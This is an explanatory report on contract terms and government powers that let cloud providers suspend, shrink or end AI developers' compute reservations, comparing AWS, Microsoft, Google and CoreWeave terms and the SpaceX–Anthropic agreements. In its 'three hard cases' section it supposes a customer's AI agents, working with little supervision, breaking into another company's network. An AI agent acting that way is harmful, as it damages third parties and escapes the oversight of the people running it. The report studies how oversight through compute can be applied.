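# Cutting or Recovering Cloud Computing Capacity for Safety Reasons: Contracts, Government Orders and Customer Checks

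## What a compute reservation is and what it means to cut one

A compute reservation is an agreement in which a provider, a company that rents out computing capacity, holds a stated amount of that capacity for one customer. AI developers use the capacity for training, which means building a model from data, and for inference, which means running the finished model for users. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) observed that developers often rent capacity because data centres cost so much to build.

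Cutting a reservation means stopping, shrinking or ending the supply of computing capacity before the reserved period is over. Providers have the technical means to do this. Heim and colleagues rated revoking a customer's access as highly feasible and noted that providers do it widely. Whether a provider is allowed to do it because an AI system, or the person running it, has become dangerous depends mostly on the wording of contracts and on what governments can order.

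### The machines and the companies that rent them out

The scarce part of cloud computing capacity is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. A node is a single computer with its own memory and storage and one or more accelerators. Linked nodes form a cluster, and a data centre houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling. Training a large model takes thousands of chips in one place, so the biggest customers negotiate for whole clusters. Smaller customers rent instances, each of which is a whole machine or part of one.

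Hyperscalers are large general clouds, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, that rent out accelerators alongside storage, databases and other services. Specialised GPU clouds, or neoclouds, buy accelerators and lease them out as their main business. One of them, CoreWeave, had revenue of $5.1 billion in 2025 and ended the year with 43 data centres, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. It competes with the hyperscalers, though several of them are its customers. AI developers have also begun leasing to one another, as SpaceX does to Anthropic.

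Many providers lease their buildings from landlords. Mondaq, a site that carries law-firm articles, published an overview of GPU rental in 2026 that lists space, cooling, networking capacity and steady power as what data-centre operators contribute. CoreWeave warns its investors that in leased buildings it may not control the generators and fuel tanks, and that after a power failure it could depend on the landlord and the utility to restore supply. A landlord may therefore be able to turn off an AI developer's machines without having a contract with the developer. However, the landlord would struggle to tell which load to drop because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other work such as a climate simulation.

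### Ways of holding capacity

A customer can hold capacity in at least six ways. AWS's *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options* describes the first four in the table below (EC2 is AWS's machine rental service). Large AI developers also sign take-or-pay leases, which require them to pay for the contracted capacity whether or not they use it, and some companies buy their own chips.

| Way of holding | Who physically controls the chips | Who pays for idle chips |
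|---|---|---|
| On demand | Provider | Provider, until a customer starts a machine; from then on the customer, even if the machine does nothing |
| Interruptible | Provider, which may take the machine back at any time | Provider, until a customer starts a machine; from then on the customer |
| Reserved | Provider | Customer |
| Committed spending | Provider | Customer owes the promised sum; the provider carries any chips it has not rented out |
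| Take-or-pay lease of a whole cluster | Provider, though a landlord may control the power | Customer |
| Outright purchase | Owner, though a landlord may control the power | Owner |

Interruptible capacity is the easiest to cut. AWS sells spare machines at steep discounts as Spot Instances, on the condition that it can take them back when it needs them. AWS's *Spot Instance interruptions* uses the word "reclaims" for this. Customers normally get two minutes' warning, according to AWS's *Spot Instance interruption notices*, and AWS recommends Spot Instances for work that can tolerate an interruption.

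A cloud "reservation" can hold machines or only provide a discount. An AWS Capacity Reservation holds machines in a particular location. According to AWS's *Reserve compute capacity with EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations*, a Savings Plan, or a Reserved Instance that covers a whole region, gives a discount in exchange for a commitment of one or three years but holds no machines. Cancelling that discount would not take chips away from anyone, so the first thing to establish about any reservation is whether it holds machines.

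A customer pays for reserved machines whether or not it uses them. AWS's *Capacity Reservation pricing and billing* gives the example of a customer that reserves 20 machines, runs 15, and pays the ordinary on-demand rate for all 20. A customer can cancel a reservation for immediate use at any time. If the reservation is for a future date, the customer cannot reduce it below the number of machines it committed to until the commitment ends, and cancelling early may bring a charge.

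GPU clusters come with stricter terms. AWS rents them as Capacity Blocks of up to 64 instances, which customers can book up to eight weeks ahead but cannot cancel, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*. A block can last up to six months, as AWS (2026) stated when it extended the product to its regions for US government work. Half an hour before a block expires, AWS starts shutting down any instances still running. AWS can therefore empty a cluster on schedule, but a customer who wants to leave in the second week has no right to stop paying.

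Take-or-pay leases run much longer. CoreWeave sells most of its capacity this way, on contracts that averaged about five years at the end of 2025. At that point its customers had committed to $60.7 billion of future service. The company pays for its data centres mainly with debt supported by those contracts. A safety cut that stopped the customer's payments would therefore also affect the lenders, which gives a provider a strong reason to resist such a cut.

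Scarce supply has pushed more customers into multi-year contracts. Companies of any size could once rent a cluster without one, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal story published in the Hindustan Times. Then the leading AI developers took up the supply, and providers began to demand multi-year contracts, often with as much as 30% of the cost upfront. Over the past year, the hourly price of an Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator, rose 60% on one-year contracts. Some companies now reserve more capacity than they need as a hedge, and some startups whose expected customers never came are reselling their unused capacity.

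When a company buys its computing hardware outright, no cloud provider is involved. Meta, for instance, owns and operates its own data centres, so there is no rental contract to invoke for the capacity it uses there. Heim and colleagues wanted their scheme to cover such companies too, so that nobody could escape it by labelling their use of chips as internal.

### Five ways to cut 1,000 GPUs

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 GPUs for a year at an invented price of $2 per GPU per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the contract is worth $17.52 million. Some months into the contract, the provider learns that somebody is using the GPUs for something dangerous.

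A *suspension* is a temporary stop of service while the contract remains in force. For example, the provider locks the customer out for two weeks, then restores access. The customer keeps its claim on all 1,000 GPUs for the rest of the year. Those two weeks come to 336,000 GPU-hours, or $672,000, and the contract has to specify who bears the loss.

*Termination* ends the contract and the customer's claim to the GPUs. Termination for cause requires a breach by the other side or an event named in the contract. Termination for convenience requires no reason, normally only notice. Many long contracts have a non-cancellable period in which neither side may terminate for convenience. If that period covers the whole year here, a provider with a strong suspicion but no proven breach or listed event cannot end the contract.

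A *reduction* lowers the amount of capacity but keeps the contract in place. For example, a customer might go from 1,000 GPUs to 600. The term applies regardless of who caused the reduction.

In a *return*, the customer hands 400 GPUs back and stops paying for them, which would save it about $3.5 million with six months left. In a *reclaim*, the provider takes the 400 GPUs back whether or not the customer agrees. Either one reduces the contract if it covers only some of the GPUs. If it covers all of them, the provider has nothing left to supply, though duties such as paying outstanding bills may remain.

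Switching the machines off, or idling them, is different from all of these. A customer worried about its own model can stop 400 GPUs this afternoon without asking anybody, but under take-or-pay it still owes the rent. It can also restart them whenever it wants, and no one else has a say in that decision.

### Why regulators take an interest in computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes what makes computing power easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Governments can detect it, because large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. They can withhold it, because a chip is a physical object that only one party can have at a time, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely. They can also measure it, by counting chips or the calculations they perform. The supply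 chain is also narrow, because a handful of companies dominate the design and manufacture of the chips.

Governments have already based rules on the number of operations (single calculations) used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26, though the government has since revoked the order.

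Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), who made this case in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, acknowledged several limits. They conceded that better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the computing power that any given ability requires, and that some specialised models need little to begin with. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. They also warned that control over computing power can serve authoritarian governments and entrenched companies as readily as it serves safety. They proposed confining controls to very large users and adding judicial review and other safeguards.

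The idea that cloud companies in particular should do some of this work comes largely from *Governing Through the Cloud*. Heim and colleagues compared providers to banks, which must identify their customers and block illicit payments, and to airlines, which must check passengers and sometimes refuse to board them. They proposed four roles for providers. As a securer, the provider protects models and data from theft and its machines from attack. As a record keeper, it keeps high-level information about who used how much computing power, most of which it already collects for billing. As a verifier, it checks who the customer is, what type of work the machines are doing and how much computing power that work has used. As an enforcer, it restricts or withdraws access when a customer breaks the rules.

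Only the enforcer's role requires a right to cut capacity, and the paper described several ways a provider could fill it. A provider could withhold capacity for a very large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. It could slow a workload during an investigation, much as a bank delays a suspicious transfer, or it could turn the workload off, reduce the customer's resources or shut the customer out. It could act on a regulator's ruling or on its own terms of service. In 2024, providers could act only against accounts, because cutting off a particular model would have required looking at the customer's code or data.

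Heim and colleagues offered all this as a conceptual model to start a debate, and built their case study on the executive order that is no longer in force. The debate has since moved towards inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the same four roles carry over, because the companies that host training also serve finished models, but that they are harder to perform when the provider handles many small automated requests instead of a few long training runs. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing inference and found that commercial technology already exists for 15, but rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Ansari also reports the fundamental criticism that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do not depend on a small number of clouds.

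### Four conditions for a useful right

A right to cut a compute reservation helps safety only if someone holds it, can use it in time and can apply it to the right user, and if that user cannot replace the lost capacity elsewhere. A right that fails any of these conditions may still have commercial value, but it will do little about a dangerous system.

Physical control of the hardware does not determine who has the right to cut a reservation. In the example of the 1,000 GPUs, the provider can shut them off at any time during the year, but the contract may forbid it to do so without a proven breach. The customer can stop its own work at any time but may have no right to return the reserved capacity.

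How quickly a provider can cut capacity varies widely. A Spot Instance normally gets two minutes' notice. If the provider could terminate only on thirty days' notice, the dangerous user would have another 720,000 GPU-hours before the cut took effect.

A cutoff is harder to target when the party that signed the contract is not the party running the work. Some venture-capital firms now reserve clusters and rent them to the startups they fund, and in July 2026 the startup investor Y Combinator launched a cluster for its own companies, according to Hindustan Times. A provider that cut off such an account to stop one startup would probably stop the others too, and it could not avoid this without knowing which startup was which. Rules requiring providers to identify their customers address part of this problem.

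Replacement is the condition that a contract between two parties can do least about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a customer refused by one provider can spread its work across several others or move it to another country. The present shortage makes this harder, since few providers have 1,000 GPUs free at short notice and those that do want long commitments. But the shortage has also driven startups to sign with providers that lack proper security, and such a provider seems unlikely to ask a new customer why its last provider dropped it. The original provider will also want to rent out the 1,000 GPUs it recovered, and the next customer could be a reseller serving the same user.

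## When a provider may suspend or end service under its standard terms

Most customers rent computing capacity on standard terms, which the provider writes and the customer accepts when it opens an account. These terms usually give the provider broad powers to suspend or end service. The largest AI developers negotiate their own contracts, and two that CoreWeave filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) give CoreWeave much less power to do so. Under its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave may not cut off service because of unlawful use unless a binding legal demand requires it to.

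### How to read a provider's powers

A cloud contract usually consists of several documents, so the first thing to check is which one prevails if they conflict. At AWS, the terms for a particular service prevail over the main customer agreement, which in turn prevails over policies such as the list of forbidden uses. In CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, the order form for a particular purchase prevails, so one sentence in it can remove a power that the main agreement grants.

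An *acceptable-use policy* lists the uses a provider forbids. Microsoft's *For Online Services*, part of its product terms, prohibits uses that break the law, violate the rights of others or attempt unauthorised access to any device, account or network. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) also prohibits content that creates a risk to public safety or health. CoreWeave reserves the right to act against uses the policy does not describe if it considers them within the policy's scope. Neither company's list includes training dangerous AI models.

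A *security-risk* clause lets a provider act without proving a breach. The AWS (2026) customer agreement, updated in June, lets AWS suspend service if it reasonably determines that a customer's use poses a security risk to its services or to any third party. It may also suspend service if the use could harm its systems or other customers, could be fraudulent, or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. Because the clause covers third parties, AWS could use it to stop an attack on a company that has no contract with AWS.

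AWS may also end the agreement immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". A request need not be legally binding, so AWS could act on a letter from an official who has no authority to issue an order.

The *suspension* clause determines how much the provider can cut and how fast. AWS may suspend some or all of its services, for the customer or for a single end user, as soon as it gives notice, without allowing the customer time to fix the problem first. AWS also requires customers to suspend an end user immediately when they learn of a violation by that user, which is useful when only the customer can tell its users apart.

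*Termination for cause* normally takes longer. Either side must give the other 30 days to remedy a material breach. AWS can skip that period if it already has grounds to suspend and the problem cannot be remedied. It can also terminate if the problem remains 30 days after a suspension. AWS promises to leave the customer's data in place for 30 days after an ordinary termination, but not after a termination for cause, so a dangerous model and the evidence of how the customer used it could both be lost.

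AWS may end its agreement with any customer on 30 days' notice, which is known as *termination for convenience*. A provider that suspects danger but cannot point to a breach may have no other clause to rely on, and the customer can keep using the service until the notice period ends. The AWS agreement leaves earlier commitments to buy services, such as Reserved Instances, in force, so anyone checking this power also needs to read the terms of those commitments.

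The clauses on *fees* determine who bears the cost of a suspension. AWS may bill the customer for charges incurred during the suspension, or may choose to bill them only if it reinstates the account. In the earlier example of 1,000 GPUs at $2 an hour, AWS would decide whether the customer owed $672,000 in charges for a two-week suspension.

A *limit of liability* caps what the provider owes if it wrongly suspends or ends service. AWS accepts no liability for lost profits or for the unavailability of its services, and its total liability cannot exceed what the customer paid for the affected services in the preceding 12 months. The caps in Microsoft's Online Subscription Agreement and CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) are also based on 12 months of payments. These limits make it fairly cheap for a provider to act on a suspicion, but a customer whose provider made a mistake can expect little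 compensation.

Providers can rewrite all of these clauses, but some changes take effect sooner than others. AWS can change its agreement by posting a new version, which binds customers at once. Under the terms Google (2026) lodged for a UK government purchasing scheme, a material change normally takes effect after 30 days. Microsoft keeps its online terms fixed for the length of a subscription, so a new clause on dangerous AI would bind existing subscribers only when they renewed or bought something new.

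### Four providers compared

The table below compares the suspension powers of three hyperscalers and one specialised GPU cloud. Microsoft's Online Subscription Agreement dates from March 2019. Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* describe how a suspension works, and ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, describes Google's September 2026 revisions.

| Provider | Main grounds for suspension | Notice | Can it cut only part? | Does the customer keep paying? |
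|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Security risk, possible harm, liability or fraud, material breach, non-payment, insolvency | Takes effect as soon as AWS gives notice | Yes, down to one end user | Yes, if AWS chooses to bill |
| Microsoft Azure | Breach of the acceptable-use policy or other terms, risk of unauthorised access to customer data, unanswered infringement claim, non-payment | Advance notice, unless Microsoft reasonably believes it must act immediately; 30 days for non-payment | Yes, and it must cut no more than necessary | The suspension clause has no rule on fees; unused commitments expire |
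| Google Cloud | Breach of policy or terms, late payment, risk of non-payment with some payment methods | Usually a warning; none in some emergencies | Yes, by project | Google may charge a full month if it finds bad faith, according to ConductAtlas |
| CoreWeave, standard terms | Material violation of its terms, breach of the acceptable-use policy, non-payment | Immediate for a violation | Yes, it can disable a single resource | Yes, until it cancels the order |

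Microsoft's terms restrict the provider most. It must limit a suspension to the "minimum necessary part" of the service and lift it once the reason for it no longer exists. If one dangerous job were running on 100 of a customer's 1,000 GPUs, Microsoft would have to leave the other 900 running if it could tell which GPUs the job was using. If the customer has not fully dealt with the problem after 60 days, Microsoft may end the subscription and delete the customer's data. It may also end the subscription of any customer whose use it has suspended more than twice in 12 months. The agreement's section on termination does not let Microsoft end an ordinary paid subscription for convenience.

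Google can suspend service to a single project, the unit customers use to divide up their machines and data. It then shuts down the project's workloads and locks users out. A customer that keeps a risky experiment in a separate project might therefore lose only that experiment. But if Google suspends a person who is the sole owner of several projects, all of those projects shut down too.

Google Cloud can suspend service, terminate it or do both when a customer breaches its acceptable-use policy. It normally emails the project's owner first, but may skip this step if the violation creates an emergency security issue. Most customers who appeal hear back within two business days. An appeal can reverse a mistaken cutoff fairly quickly, although two days is a long time for a company whose product depends on the service.

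Earlier wording recorded by ConductAtlas gave customers 30 days to remedy a material breach before Google could terminate for that reason. Since the September revision, according to the site, Google no longer has to give business customers those 30 days if Google itself decides that the breach cannot be fixed. AWS has a similar exception. This could matter a great deal in a safety case, since a customer cannot undo an attack or take back a leaked model.

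Under its standard terms, CoreWeave may suspend a customer's reserved capacity as soon as the customer materially violates the terms, and may then cancel the order effective the last day of the month in which the violation occurred. CoreWeave refunds the unused part of the customer's payment, but deducts the extra amount that the customer's usage so far would have cost at on-demand rates.

Suppose the customer in the earlier example paid its $17.52 million in advance and CoreWeave cancelled the order after half a year. The customer would have used 4.38 million GPU-hours, worth $8.76 million at the contract price. If CoreWeave charged for that use at an on-demand rate of $3 an hour, the bill would be $13.14 million, and the refund would fall from $8.76 million to $4.38 million. At $4 an hour, the customer would get nothing back. CoreWeave could meanwhile rent the GPUs to someone else, so it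 would have little financial reason to keep a dangerous customer that had paid in advance.

### What the largest customers negotiate

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, covers bare-metal capacity (machines dedicated to one customer, which runs its own software on them). CoreWeave may suspend this service on its own initiative only if OpenAI fails to pay undisputed fees. It may also suspend service for mutually agreed outages, for force majeure (an event beyond its control) and to comply with certain legal demands.

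The contract defines those legal demands narrowly. A law-enforcement order, subpoena or injunction must expressly require the suspension. A regulator's demand must be legally binding, and the regulator must have authority over CoreWeave or its affiliates. Unlike AWS, CoreWeave could not rely on these provisions to act on an informal government request. If CoreWeave suspends service, it must do so for the shortest time required, tell OpenAI immediately if the law allows, and help OpenAI challenge a law-enforcement order or injunction if OpenAI wants to. OpenAI stops paying for the lost service unless the suspension resulted solely from OpenAI's own breach.

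OpenAI still has to follow the acceptable-use policy attached to the contract. But if it breaks the policy or uses the service unlawfully, CoreWeave's only remedy is an indemnity, a promise by OpenAI to cover the cost of claims that third parties bring against CoreWeave. The contract expressly bars CoreWeave from terminating over such use. It also exempts this indemnity from the general cap on liability, so serious misuse could cost OpenAI a lot. That gives OpenAI a reason to prevent misuse, but it doesn't stop the machines during the misuse.

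CoreWeave can also terminate for other material breaches that OpenAI fails to remedy in time, but it generally has to keep supplying the service, at OpenAI's expense, for a transition period afterward. CoreWeave redacted the lengths of the remedy and transition periods from the public version. The transition period protects OpenAI's users from a sudden outage, but it would make termination a slow response to an emergency.

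The contract also bars CoreWeave from looking at OpenAI's data except to meet legal demands, and CoreWeave may collect only operational statistics that cannot reveal that data. If OpenAI were running something dangerous, CoreWeave would probably learn of it only from OpenAI or a victim. Under its standard terms, by contrast, CoreWeave can read any information it reasonably believes necessary to investigate violations or protect public safety.

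CoreWeave has more control under its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, filed in 2025. It may temporarily limit service at its sole discretion for emergency maintenance or to protect its own systems and those of its suppliers, and it may also do so to comply with a government or court order. The suspension clause does not cover risks to anyone else. However, breaking the acceptable-use policy breaches the contract, and CoreWeave may terminate if the breach is material and Meta does not remedy it within the notice period. CoreWeave has again redacted the length of that period.

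After such a termination, Meta would owe all the fees for the rest of the term, less whatever CoreWeave earned by renting or selling the machines to others. If those terms applied to the 1,000 GPUs with half a year left, the customer would owe $8.76 million before that deduction. If CoreWeave found a new customer at $1.50 an hour, it would earn $6.57 million and the old customer would owe $2.19 million. CoreWeave would receive the same total either way, as long as the old customer could pay. This removes much of CoreWeave's financial reason to resist a cut, including its worry about lenders who rely on the contract for repayment.

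Two contracts from one provider cannot show what the whole market does, but a large developer has clear reasons to want such terms. A company that has built a product on a reserved cluster could be badly harmed if its supplier misjudged a security risk and cut off access. OpenAI is also better placed than CoreWeave to know what its models are doing. But a provider's power to cut off service for safety reasons is most useful when the developer has misjudged the danger or is unwilling to act, and the OpenAI contract leaves the decision with the developer in those situations.

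Some customers may also want step-in rights, which generally let a customer take over a service that its supplier is failing to provide. Mondaq's overview of GPU rental mentions these rights among the terms that the parties have to consider. If a contract did not exclude safety suspensions from a step-in right, a customer might try to use it to restart machines that the provider had deliberately stopped.

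### Three hard cases

If a customer were training a model that could help people make biological weapons, in a country where no law forbids the training, AWS could argue that the work poses a security risk to third parties or could expose someone to liability. The argument is uncertain while the model is in training, because nobody has used it yet and a court might take "security risk" to mean a risk to computer systems. AWS would have a stronger legal basis for ending the agreement for convenience with 30 days' notice, but the training could continue during those 30 days.

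Microsoft would find it harder to suspend or end service in this case. Its acceptable-use policy restricts applications in which a failure of the service could kill or seriously injure someone, whereas here the danger comes from a model that works as intended. Microsoft can also limit access to its own generative AI services if it has a reasonable basis to believe that a customer's use or the output breaks its rules, but that power would not obviously apply to a model that a customer trains on rented GPUs.

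CoreWeave's standard policy fits the case best, because it prohibits content that creates a risk to public safety. The customer might object that an unreleased model is not "content", but CoreWeave needs only to decide in good faith that the customer has violated the policy. The Meta contract incorporates a version of the same policy, so CoreWeave could try to terminate for breach, though only after giving Meta time to fix the problem. CoreWeave could not act against OpenAI without a binding legal demand.

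Standard terms deal much more easily with an attack on a third party. If a customer's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into another company's network, AWS could suspend the customer immediately because of the security risk to that company. Microsoft and CoreWeave prohibit unauthorised access, and Google could suspend without warning if the violation created an emergency security issue. The customer could not avoid suspension by arguing that its agents acted on their own. AWS holds customers responsible for activity under their accounts whether or not they authorised it, and CoreWeave can suspend service even for unintentional violations.

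The provider still has to find out about the attack. AWS promises not to access customers' content except to maintain or provide its services or to comply with the law. The victim may notice first, and how soon AWS cut off service would then depend on how quickly the victim could trace the attack to AWS and persuade AWS that it was real.

The negotiated contracts are poorly suited to stopping the same attack. CoreWeave could suspend Meta at once if the agents threatened CoreWeave's own network, but if they attacked only an outsider, it could only terminate for breach, which is slower. If the agents belonged to OpenAI, CoreWeave could ask OpenAI to stop them. OpenAI must make commercially reasonable efforts to suspend a user who causes a violation, within a commercially reasonable time. AWS sets a stricter duty for its customers, who must suspend such a user immediately. The victim could seek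 an injunction expressly ordering CoreWeave to act, but the attack might well be over before a court ruled.

The third customer has done nothing provably wrong but refuses to let anyone audit its work. Microsoft has the clearest right to insist on an audit. Its Customer Agreement, as republished by the reseller Exabytes, lets Microsoft verify a customer's compliance at any time, on 30 days' notice and at Microsoft's expense, by sending an independent auditor or asking the customer to audit itself. A customer that refused would be in breach. But the audit covers compliance with the agreement, so a customer could pass it while training a model that the agreement does not forbid. A self-audit would also depend on the suspected customer's honesty.

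The customer's refusal matters less under CoreWeave's standard terms, because CoreWeave can examine the information itself when it investigates a possible violation. Under the AWS agreement, customers have no duty to accept an audit, and refusing one is not a listed ground for suspension. AWS could still use its right to terminate for convenience as leverage, by giving 30 days' notice and offering to withdraw it if the customer cooperated. CoreWeave has no such leverage over OpenAI, because the public version of their contract contains no right to terminate for convenience.

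## Taking capacity back: the SpaceX agreements with Anthropic

In May 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that SpaceX, which he runs, would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" it was renting to Anthropic if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". SpaceX had just agreed to rent Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Willison (2026) reproduced Musk's posts the next day in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*.

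Both companies have since described their agreements to the SEC. The terms they reported give SpaceX a different power, to end the agreements without giving a reason. It cannot give notice until early 2027, and it must keep supplying Anthropic for 90 days after giving notice.

### Musk's claim

SpaceX both supplies Anthropic and competes with it. In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, which develops the Grok models. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes Grok as one of the world's most advanced frontier models. That same February, Musk accused Claude of hating several ethnic groups, heterosexuals and men, and called this "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

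By May Musk had changed his mind. He wrote that he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff, learning what they do to ensure that Claude is good for humanity, and that they had impressed him. He said SpaceX would rent capacity to AI companies that took "the right steps" to ensure this, just as it launches satellites for its competitors. Musk was therefore describing a judgement about the customer before the deal as well as a right to take the capacity back afterwards, but he gave no criteria for either. Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harming humanity, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

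The formal announcement of the deal included no such right. In the Fortune article *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, Roytburg (2026) found it unclear whether the contract did. Gene Munster, an investor she interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years. He attributed the remaining 20% to Musk's habit of changing his mind, and thought the wording of the provision mattered less than who was in charge of it.

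Musk says SpaceX has this right, but neither company's later filings appear to have settled whether it exists. Published accounts of those filings cover the price, the length of the agreements and the notice period, and none reports a clause about harm to humanity. There could still be one, because a company summarising a contract for investors can leave out some of the grounds for ending it. Only the full text could settle the matter, and SpaceX argued to the SEC that it did not have to file the agreements. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that compares company filings, reported at the end of October that SpaceX had not filed them.

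### The terms the companies reported

SpaceX first disclosed the terms on 20 May, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. Either party could terminate on 90 days' notice, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2026). The payments would total nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The agreements covered Colossus 1 and part of Colossus II, a newer and larger data centre.

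Eight days later Musk described the deal as "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the capacity back if computing power became very scarce, which is a commercial reason rather than a concern about harm to humanity. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reported that he also promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp".

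SpaceX stated in its final prospectus, dated 12 June, that either side could give notice only after an initial three months. Campbell, in *Elon Musk's Very Loud IPO Quiet Period*, argued that investors should have had such details from the start. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* reconciled the prospectus with Musk's account by adding the 90 days' notice to the three months, for a total of about six months. But Musk's post, read literally, puts the 90 days after the 180, so neither side could leave for about nine months.

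In the registration statement it filed on 26 October for its own listing, Anthropic said that it had signed and amended several agreements with SpaceX's AI subsidiary since May. It had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, and expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, probably in December. Two of the agreements have non-cancellable periods, one ending in January 2027 and the other in March 2027. After that, either party may cancel on 90 days' written notice. Anthropic kept these terms in its amended filing of 10 November, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*.

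The table below lists these accounts in order. In the first three rows, the last column counts from 3 May. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* gives that as the date the original deal was signed.

| Date | Who stated the terms | Payment | When either side may give 90 days' notice | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2026 | SpaceX, first public prospectus | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | At any time | About 1 August 2026 |
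| 28 May 2026 | Musk, on X | Not stated | After 180 days, if read literally | Late January 2027 |
| 12 June 2026 | SpaceX, final prospectus | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | After three months | Early November 2026 |
| 26 October and 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, registration statement | Up to $120.5 billion in all; about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | After a date in January 2027 for one agreement and in March 2027 for another | April or May 2027 for one; May or June 2027 for the other |

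The $120.5 billion is the most Anthropic could owe, and it will owe much less if either side leaves early. The non-cancellable periods matter more for safety. Under the June terms, SpaceX could have given notice from about August 2026. If those terms had still applied on 1 December, SpaceX could have given notice that day and ended the service on 1 March 2027. Instead, it agreed to a much larger deal in which it could not give notice until at least January, giving up some of whatever safety value the exit had in return for more revenue.

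### How soon SpaceX could end the service

Anthropic named only the months in which the non-cancellable periods end, so each exit date is uncertain by up to 30 days. The table below assumes that SpaceX gives notice on the day a period ends. The last column shows how long SpaceX would have to wait to exit if it discovered a danger on 1 December 2026.

| Non-cancellable period ends, and SpaceX gives notice | Agreement ends | Wait from 1 December 2026 |
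|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 1 April 2027 | 121 days |
| 31 January 2027 | 1 May 2027 | 151 days |
| 1 March 2027 | 30 May 2027 | 180 days |
| 31 March 2027 | 29 June 2027 | 210 days |

Published estimates fall at opposite ends of these ranges. Cape Fear Advisors expected the earliest exits in early April and at the end of May, which is right if the periods end at the start of the month. Infobae, an Argentine news site, put them in late April and late June, which is right if the periods end on the last day. If the agreements require SpaceX to wait until the day after a period ends, every date is one day later.

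SpaceX would therefore have to wait between four and five months to recover any of the capacity and between six and seven months to recover all of it. After March 2027, when both non-cancellable periods are over, it would still have to wait 90 days. The June agreements covered about 325,000 GPUs, which can supply 702 million GPU-hours over 90 days, and the October agreements cover more capacity. Anthropic would also pay SpaceX roughly $9 billion during a 90-day notice period at the full rate.

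A safety emergency can develop in hours or days. If AI agents running on Colossus 1 broke into another company's network, they could finish the attack long before a notice period ran out. AWS's standard terms, by contrast, let it suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice. A 90-day exit suits a slower danger better. For example, SpaceX might lose confidence in Anthropic's precautions over a year, or learn that Anthropic was preparing a training run for the following summer.

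SpaceX may have rights to cut off service faster, such as termination for cause or suspension in an emergency, which a non-cancellable period would not normally block. The published accounts of the filings do not report any such rights, so it is unclear from them whether SpaceX may suspend service at all.

SpaceX could also switch the machines off in breach of the agreements. Anthropic could then seek an order restoring the service or claim damages. In an extreme emergency, SpaceX might accept that risk. However, a provider that has to break its contract to act will probably wait until the danger is obvious, and by then a cutoff may achieve little.

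### Is an exit without reasons good for safety?

The best argument for this kind of exit is that SpaceX could act on a suspicion without having to prove it to a judge or regulator. SpaceX also told the SEC that either party could terminate "without adverse contractual consequences". CoreWeave has no comparable right in the public version of its contract with OpenAI.

From early 2027, SpaceX could also threaten to exit, as AWS could with its 30-day notice, unless Anthropic withdrew a model or let outside experts inspect it. Anthropic would have 90 days to satisfy SpaceX or replace capacity that costs it billions of dollars a month. Replacing it would be hard in a shortage, so the threat might change Anthropic's behaviour well before the notice period ended.

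But SpaceX could make the same threat to get more money. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if data centres became scarcer, SpaceX could give notice and offer the capacity back at two or three times the price. Musk replied, "It works both ways", since Anthropic could leave if computing power became plentiful and cheap, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX's Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it*. Because SpaceX does not have to give a reason, outsiders could not easily tell a safety decision from a negotiation over price.

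SpaceX also has strong financial reasons not to cut off a dangerous customer. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google. Its own AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025. In August, Musk renamed an internal group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, citing the New York Times.

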